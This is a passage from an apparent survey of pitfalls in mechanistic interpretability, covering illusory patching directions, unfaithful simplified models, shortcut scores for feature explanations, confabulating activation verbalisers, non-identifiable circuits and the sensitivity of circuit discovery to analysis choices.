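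Their stronger objection is to the factual recall experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained that way may only return the source prompt's answer, and it probably would not work for other facts.

The rest of the dispute is about what counts as the model's own mechanism. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule out that the MLP really contains two position signals that normally cancel, but they find this implausible because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. They also concede that relabelling the axes of the toy network would make the illusory direction look like the real one, but they reply that doing this in a transformer would require mixing MLP activations with the residual stream.

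Neither side thinks that the layer 8 MLP normally carries the position signal, so they disagree less than the titles suggest. The patch shows that a direction can control the output, but it may do so through the kind of dormant route that Lin and Liu warn about. Patching the whole component is a quick check. If one direction has a large effect and the whole component has none, the claim that the model uses that direction needs much more evidence. Makelov and colleagues also recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which every signal at that token passes through.

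### Stand-ins for the model

Researchers often simplify a model before explaining it, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. The explanation then describes the simplified model, which may behave like the original only on familiar inputs.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified versions of two-layer transformers that predict closing brackets. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does in its second attention layer. The researchers simplified the models by compressing that layer's queries and keys to four dimensions. The simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on new sequences whose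 arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the originals were still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified models often made different predictions.

A different simplification, which put all of the layer's attention on the highest-scoring token, made the models look more accurate than they were. The simplified models matched the originals on everything except sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where the originals were about 75 percent accurate and the simplified models did slightly better.

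The compressed versions probably failed because the strongest directions capture coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and miss finer ones that matter on unfamiliar sequences. In a small example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network reduced to two principal components still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature was at chance with fewer than four. A feature can therefore account for little of the variance and still be essential to the model's behaviour. Fitting the simplification on more varied data might help, but the simplification could still drop a weakly represented feature.

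Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that had learned to predict Java code one character at a time. They compressed one head at a time to 16 of its 64 dimensions. The gap was worst for a head that resembled an induction head. With that head compressed, the model agreed with the original on words that had already appeared in the same function 75 percent of the time in Java, and as little as 61 percent in other programming languages. There was no clear gap on Java with deeper nesting, so the problem does not affect every kind of new data. These models are small, and the numbers may not hold for larger ones. Researchers can easily repeat the check by running a simplified model on inputs unlike those they used to build it and seeing whether it makes the same mistakes as the original.

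### Scores earned without reading the explanation

Heap and colleagues found that a language model gave similar grades to explanations of SAE latents whether the network was trained or random. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked whether a simple rule could get a good grade without seeing the explanation.

Their test is a form of fuzzing, in which the grader judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit the explanation. Chen studied stored results from Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts explanations of latents. In snippets that activate the latent, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the snippet's peak. In the other snippets, it marks n random tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating snippets, rounded up. Because n also counts weakly active tokens, the non-activating snippets get more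 marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

Chen's rule answers "yes" unless a snippet has exactly n marks. On 1,001 stored runs for 500 GPT-2 small latents, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating snippets, so guessing gets 0.5. The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplies n. Another version uses only the marks in the run and answers "yes" if a snippet has fewer marks than the run's maximum. In a preregistered test on 500 other latents, it scored 0.902 and the language models 0.844. On a small set of runs from Gemma, the comparison was inconclusive.

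There is a limit to what any rule of this kind can achieve. If it uses only some property of the marks, then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between that property's distributions in activating and non-activating snippets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Chen therefore rebuilt the test so that both kinds of snippet had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule dropped to 0.499, as it should. But the score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original graders, which had been 0.861 in Chen's own run, changed by only 0.001. The shortcut was available, but this grader does not seem to have relied on it.

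In another kind of test, simulation, a language model uses the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Neuronpedia's stored snippets are 17 tokens long, and 91 percent of the activating ones peak on the ninth token because the software centres each snippet on its peak. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 without using any explanation.

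Chen then cut 64-token passages at random positions, where always choosing the centre gives a correlation of only 0.003. On these passages, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between latents. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. The explanations therefore contain useful information, although the original scores could not establish this.

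It is less clear whether published rankings are wrong. Chen found no evidence that centring changes which latents score highest, but the test was weak. It missed the problem in all 200 attempts when Chen deliberately added a centring cue for half the latents. For now, a score should appear next to the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation and the score with shuffled explanations.

### Tools that turn activations into text

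Some newer tools use a language model, called a verbaliser, to describe another model's activations directly. A verbaliser produces fluent text and has broad knowledge from its training, so its description can sound right even if it uses little information from the activations.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examines two methods that use a language model, the verbaliser, to describe activations in words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for an ordinary language model, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38 with Llama-3.1-8B. Given the original text instead of activations, the same model also averaged 0.64. The researchers then trained a separate model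 to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most tasks. A verbaliser could therefore succeed on these questions by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate what the target model knew from what the verbaliser knew, Li and colleagues taught the target model biographies of invented people. LIT identified the country of origin 72 percent of the time when the details fitted stereotypes about the names, but only 3 percent of the time when the details were shuffled. When both the names and the details were made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six questions. This last test is a little harsh, because a verbaliser may be unable to name an invented food it has never encountered.

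The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser and not to the target, so a faithful tool should have found nothing. LIT averaged 0.27 across the six questions, against 0.24 when both models had learned such facts. Guessing would explain some of the 0.27, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But if the target's knowledge made no difference to the score, LIT was probably using the activations only to identify the person the text was about.

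Activation Oracles are verbalisers trained on a wider range of questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that they hallucinate and give vague answers, and that text reconstruction makes them hard to evaluate too. Changing the training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. Their answers also come without any measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate it, using models trained to keep a secret word. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best calibrated. This could help users discount wild guesses, but a verbaliser that relies on its own knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time.

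Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, are meant to solve the problem through training. A verbaliser describes an activation, a second model reconstructs the activation from the description, and both learn to reduce the reconstruction error. The description must then contain information about the activation, but its claims can still be false.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released. A language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97 to 99 percent of the time. But a language model that compared the descriptions with the source text judged 76 to 93 percent of their claims unsupported or contradicted. In an example from one of the researchers' own NLAs, the source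 text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives three wrong names, including "Tracy Ellzell". A wrong name that sounds similar may still help the NLA's second model reconstruct the activation.

When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. A claim that doesn't appear in the text may still be true of the model, which might have inferred something the text leaves out, but users can't easily distinguish such inferences from fabrications.

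The training objective also fails to reward some true statements. For activations of length 1, the lowest expected squared error for a given description is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is zero, so the error is 2. Correctly describing the activation as "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the remaining two also average to zero, so the error is still 2. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that help a model remove noise from the activation, so it can reward "horizontal". Flow-NLA slowed the growth of unsupported claims but did not eliminate them.

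Other results suggest that good reconstruction is weak evidence of a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system by Chalnev, whose descriptions could be used to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good. Zhang and Turner found that natural language autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility.

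*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests each claim in a description separately by reversing it, leaving the rest unchanged, and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. A claim is "grounded" if the reconstruction depends on it, so a false claim can be grounded and a true one can fail to be. The edits have to be precise, because changing more than the intended claim can make it look several times more grounded than it is.

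Even a grounded description may misidentify what an internal state represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers a description of a model as believing that it is being tested. The existing checks show that the internal state differs between test-like and ordinary prompts. But a state that represented artificial wording or benchmark formatting would differ in the same way. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need tests that look like ordinary use and ordinary requests that look like tests.

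Testing the tools on tasks with known answers is more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured whether NLAs could reveal a model's hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled it, or detect when it was making something up. The NLAs' performance on all of these tasks improved early in training, but longer training made it worse on some.

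## When several incompatible explanations fit equally well

Sometimes two contradictory explanations both pass every check researchers apply. This problem differs from a dormant direction or a grader that could succeed by counting marks, which a good enough check will expose.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind could, in principle, determine its value. Suppose an instrument reports only the sum of two numbers, a + b. A million readings will give a precise sum but won't show whether a is 2 and b is 5 or the reverse. Formally, a statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. If two values produce the same distribution, larger samples and better error bars cannot distinguish them, because they only sharpen the estimate of what the data already determine.

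Two explanations of a network can differ without conflicting, for instance by covering different behaviours or describing the same behaviour at different levels of detail. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count explanations as incompatible only if they have the same target and level of detail but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

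### Too many explanations or too many pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies two sources of the problem. One is underspecification, in which the permitted explanations are so varied that many of them fit. Suppose a probe reads two activations, u and v, that both equal the property it has to predict on every input in the dataset. The probe w × u + (1 − w) × v is then perfect for every value of w. The remedy is to restrict the probe, but the result depends on the restriction. Minimizing the sum of squared weights gives w = ½, while allowing only one non-zero weight gives w = 0 or w = 1.

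Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. Restricting the explanations doesn't solve this, because the redundancy is in the network. The remedy is to test the network further, usually by intervening on it in more ways.

*Dead Salmons* makes this precise by treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Let C be the network together with the inputs of interest, and let q be a question about it, such as "what is the output if this head is set to zero?" The distribution μ states how much each question counts. An explanation e comes from a permitted set ℰ and gives the answer Sₑ(q), while the true answer is q(C). An error measure D compares the two. The expected error of the explanation is

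L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))], with q drawn from μ

The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest expected error, ignoring harmless differences such as a rotation of the axes. Identifiability depends on the questions, the permitted explanations and the error measure as well as on the network. Familiar scores can be written in terms of L. For example, interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are equally weighted interchange interventions and D is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

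The paper's example of overdetermination is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. There are four possible circuits, and everything outside a circuit is set to 0. The table assumes that X is 1 half the time. Its last column gives equal weight to five questions: what the output is with no intervention, with A forced to 0 or to 1, and with B forced to 0 or to 1.

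| Circuit | Expected error, no interventions | Expected error, with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three circuits fit equally well. Forcing A to 1 helps separate them because the network then always outputs 1, while the circuit with only B does not depend on A and still outputs X. A preference for small circuits would have ruled out the pair, the only circuit that answers all five questions correctly, and left the circuits with only A and only B tied. Since A and B are interchangeable, no even-handed preference could break that tie.

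Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly. In a real network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. For example, the backup name movers in the IOI circuit take over only when the main ones are missing. Until someone finds the right intervention, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of picking one.

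### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many explanations of a network would meet the field's own criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every circuit in it.

Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways, and the team tried both. The first is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. The team ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations and the interpretations of the neurons feeding into it. Each perfect circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

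The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The team tested only two of the 56 logical formulas for XOR of the depth they considered. Even after leaving out redundant mappings, they found 159 ways to map these two formulas onto the network with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1. Both formulas had such mappings, so even this more demanding causal test could not show which algorithm the network used or where.

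Some of the ambiguity comes from describing continuous activations as logic gates. If a neuron adds its two binary inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, while a cutoff between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Either reading counts if the search finds consistent gates for the later neurons. Describing the neuron as adding its inputs would avoid that choice. The counts therefore exaggerate the number of substantially different explanations, although the team ignored trivial changes such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

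Larger networks had more explanations. In networks trained on logic gates, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The team skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable, so the true numbers of interpretations are higher.

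Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging, because language models use the same components for many tasks. But many explanations still fit a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The researchers could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked on the training images. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network. Nobody has done an equivalent count for a language model, and it would be impossible by brute force.

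### Alignments that can fit anything

Researchers usually allow only linear maps when they align an algorithm's variables with a network for interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search, for example, rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs and rotates back. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, and there is evidence that networks represent some properties non-linearly.

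In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
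4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The argument depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces unique activations, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input, compute the values of the algorithm's variables, and, after a swap, output activations that lead to the required result. The map then does the computation that the researcher meant to attribute to the network.

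Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. In one task, the network under study received two pairs of vectors and had to answer yes if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the variables became much harder to find in the last of the network's three layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps scored above 80 percent even on an untrained network, where guessing would score about 50 percent.

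They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Non-linear maps reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because untrained models can't do the task and so violate its fifth assumption.

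In the experiments, one algorithm for the vector task, which began by copying the first vector, stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. The researchers think their maps were too small to fit it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The IOI maps did, however, work on held-out examples.

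Simpler maps were more informative. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, progressively simpler maps could fit it, and linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. A high score with a linear map is therefore better evidence than one with a powerful map, but only if the network represents the variable linearly. The researchers call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers had the same argument about probes years ago, and control tasks and measures of probe complexity helped but didn't settle it.

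### The dispute over group multiplication

Three teams have studied how small networks learn to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of those 120. The shuffles, with this rule for combining them, form the symmetric group S₅. The network receives two shuffles, x and y, and has to output their combination, xy. Each neuron in its single hidden layer adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and a ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero.

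Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns each shuffle g a matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). The "sign" representation uses the number 1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the others, and the "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. In their account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(xyz⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. The trace is largest when z = xy, because the shuffles then cancel out.

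Their evidence looked strong. In their main network, the traces from these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, exactly as many as the two representations need. When the researchers removed the directions for the standard representation of xy from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the directions for x alone and y alone made no difference.

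In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and task but reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons took nearly constant values on cosets, which are sets of shuffles such as "all those that send card 1 to position 5". In a neuron for this coset, the number for x and the number for y cancel exactly when xy sends card 1 to position 5. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of card and position hold is enough to identify the shuffle. The networks also used other kinds of cosets.

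Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where it is only multiplication by 1 or −1. They also tested their coset account by intervening in 128 networks. When they reversed the signs of the numbers for x alone or y alone, the numbers no longer cancelled and accuracy fell to zero. When they reversed both, the numbers still cancelled and accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, so that neurons no longer ignored negative sums, reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

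Some of the evidence fit both accounts equally well. In the standard representation, the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹) is the number of cards that xyz⁻¹ leaves in place, minus 1. It leaves one card in place for each card that xy and z send to the same position. The permutations that send a given card to a given position form a coset, so the trace is the number of such cosets that xy and z share, minus 1. A network that counted shared cosets would therefore produce exactly the logits that Chughtai and colleagues took as a sign of matrix multiplication.

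Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, looked at how the neurons' weights fit together. They found that the networks had learned small sets of vectors that the representation matrices merely rearrange. For the standard representation, this is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and there is at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs (b, b′). Up to scaling, the circuit's score for an answer z is

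−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

where the sum covers all the pairs and a is a fixed vector.

If the five vectors have length 1, the dot product of any two different ones is −¼. When z is correct, the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every vector unchanged. Pairs with b = b′ then contribute zero because of the ReLU, and every other active pair adds a quarter of its activation to the score. When z is wrong, the matrix maps some b′ to a different vector b. The dot product of b and the transformed b′ is then 1, so if that pair is active, its whole activation is subtracted from the score. The network can compute this score without multiplying ρ(x) by ρ(y).

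The new description explains why both earlier accounts looked sound. The weights from an input to a neuron fit it if and only if they have both properties the earlier teams found, one involving representations and the other cosets. Each team correctly described individual neurons, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU step as a black box. Stander and colleagues did not say which of the many possible cancelling values the network used, and they left out the bias term.

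The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and requires 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by converting them into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 networks. Proofs based on the coset account gave a lower bound of 0 percent for every network. Proofs based on the new account gave bounds close to 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 percent for most of the rest, and took about a third as long as checking every input. Many of the failures were in networks that visibly differed from the new account, for instance because they lacked some of the pairs. A bound of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, as the team acknowledges, because a better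 proof might have given a higher bound. But all 100 networks had both of the earlier properties, so those properties were clearly not enough to explain how the networks worked.

Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction. The original results therefore did less to confirm the coset account than they had seemed to, and in fact did little, although different results could have refuted it.

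The two earlier papers were unusually easy to compare because they shared a task and an architecture, although *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes them as partly correct but incomparable because of their methods. Closer study of the weights largely resolved the dispute for about half the networks, so it was not a true tie between complete explanations. When two published explanations seem to fit equally well, it may often be because both are unfinished.

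### Dictionaries that disagree

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same problem, because researchers often treat an SAE's dictionary as a list of the model's basic features. Lin and Liu discuss a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserted latents from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one.

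This shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, which is unsurprising and does not make the two dictionaries incompatible. Leask and co-workers found that features in a larger dictionary could be broken down into combinations of features from a smaller one, which is more troubling for the idea of basic features. A feature that looks basic at one dictionary size may therefore be a compound at another, and nothing in the training objective indicates which size is right.

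Changing only the random seed also changes the dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty. A researcher who names a feature from one SAE should therefore check whether it appears in others. Even a feature that appears in several SAEs may reflect regularities in the text, as the experiments on random transformers showed.

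If adding a direction to the activations reliably changes the output, and suitable controls do not, then the direction has a causal effect whether or not it is one of the model's basic units. Lin and Liu therefore go too far in concluding that researchers cannot justify attributing behaviour to individual features if there is no canonical dictionary. The dictionary's instability does undermine the stronger claim that the model uses a given feature as a separate part.

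### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that scientists regularly choose between theories that fit the data equally well, using criteria such as simplicity. This helps with underspecification, but often leaves more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation of their networks. They also ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more node. Other explanatory virtues may be more useful. The reconciled account of group multiplication is more complicated than either of its rivals, but it explains which representations networks prefer and supports proofs that the coset account could not.

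Realists hold that the network implements one particular algorithm, however many explanations pass our tests. They see a tie as a sign of poor evidence and a reason to keep looking. *Dead Salmons* does not reject realism, but points out that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Such evidence can be hard to find even with full access to the network. In the XOR experiment, Méloux and colleagues had every weight and could run the network on any input, but they lacked a strict enough standard for when a network implements an algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that such a standard would also have to limit the alignment map, which means assuming something about how networks represent information.

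Pragmatists reply that an explanation need not be unique if it is useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Distributed alignment search's developers defended it partly on these grounds, arguing that its explanations can still help people predict and control a model. This position is reasonable, and *Dead Salmons* largely shares it, but adds that a test of usefulness needs null models and error bars as much as any other test.

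But explanations that work equally well for one purpose may fail for another. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both predict every ordinary output. Someone who trusted either circuit and disabled its node to remove the behaviour would find the behaviour unchanged.

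## How analysis choices change the circuit that is found

Researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour because the network has redundant pathways or because they analysed it differently. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, and the table lists the main choices.

| Choice | Some options | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Logit difference, accuracy, KL divergence (how far the output probabilities move) | Some edges make the model more confident without changing its answer |
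| Ablation | Zero, a mean, an activation from another prompt | Zeros also destroy information that is the same in every prompt |
| Corrupted prompts | For IOI, swap the two names or use three new ones | Patching detects only components whose activations differ between the prompts |
| Threshold | A minimum effect per edge, or a fixed number of edges | A looser threshold lets in weaker edges |
| Granularity | Whole heads, single edges, heads at particular tokens | Keeping a head also keeps all of its outgoing connections |
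| Sample | Which prompts, and how many | An edge may matter on some prompts and not on others |

### Re-measuring the IOI circuit

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared some of these choices in work on activation patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied a larger set in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then re-measured several published circuits, including the IOI circuit.

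Wang and colleagues got their 87 percent by mean-ablating whole heads, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores. Using activations from other prompts instead of means gave lower ones, and so did ignoring token positions. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100 percent and others below zero. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which names edges at particular tokens, had a median well above 100 percent. By that measure the circuit gives the right name a larger lead than the whole model does, so it probably leaves out something that normally reduces that lead.

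A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average by the model's, which here gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89 percent. Averaging the two prompts' own percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. On the real IOI prompts, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model was almost undecided and the formula divided by nearly zero. Scores also varied widely among ordinary prompts, so a circuit that is faithful on average can be unfaithful on many individual prompts.

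Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, researchers should test a claim that names edges by ablating edges. Other choices change the question being asked. In the compiled Tracr model that computes the proportion of x's, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The edge counts as part of the circuit if researchers replace its activation with zeros, which destroys the positions, but not if they replace it with the activation from another prompt, which changes nothing.

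An earlier comparison tested three discovery methods that rely on activations from other prompts, but it treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the correct answer to the ablation the methods used and adapted two of the methods to score edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Two researchers who find different circuits may both be right, because the appropriate ablation depends on what the circuit is meant to include. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if that should be taken for granted.

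### Resampling the prompts

That defence does not apply when only the sample changes, because both researchers are then asking the same question. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied this case for EAP-IG, a popular discovery method that uses gradients to estimate how much patching each edge would change the output. Researchers average these estimates over a set of prompts and build the circuit from the highest-scoring edges.

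The team ran the discovery procedure on three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For the bootstrap, they made 100 datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, so that each dataset repeated some prompts and omitted others, and ran the whole procedure on each. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

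| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. Reusing the same prompts changed the circuits more than drawing new ones, which is odd because samples of equal size should normally vary about as much either way. The 0.561 figure may therefore exaggerate the instability. The paraphrasing figures leave out subject-verb agreement and are not strictly comparable with the others.

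Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small instead of estimating effects from gradients, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With the simplest gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce a standard deviation of half the mean to a standard error of about 5 percent of the mean, so strong edges should be found consistently, while edges near the cutoff are found in some runs but not others.

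Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, although each agreed with the model on about 80 percent of prompts. On IOI, circuits of six and nine edges shared only one. Both IOI circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so neither explained the behaviour and there was little reason to expect them to match.

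Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They distinguish instability from non-identifiability, because larger samples or better estimates might remove some of the instability they found.

### 15,840 analyses of one task

These experiments mostly changed one thing at a time. Psychologists use multiverse analysis to repeat a study under every defensible combination of choices and see how often the conclusion changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied this method to IOI in GPT-2 small, following a preregistered plan.

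The grid combined six discovery objectives, seven kinds of ablation, up to four kinds of corrupted prompts, four metrics, three thresholds, two sets of prompt templates and five random samples, giving 15,840 specifications. A seventh objective crashed. Every option came from published software. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of the specifications, which left 7,561 with a result.

Mahale asked whether circuits could serve as evidence under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. Mahale therefore used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short claim about its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed), which allows nine combinations.

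The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, chosen at random, lead to different claims. If n_c of the N specifications lead to claim c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1))

Suppose four analyses conclude A, A, B and C. They form six pairs, and only the pair of A's agrees, so the flip rate is 5/6, or about 0.83. The formula also gives 1 − (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 3) = 5/6.

For the IOI circuits, the flip rate was 73.2 percent, compared with a maximum of about 89 percent for nine claims. The most common claim, a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1 percent of the specifications. The next most common, a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5 percent. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4 percent.

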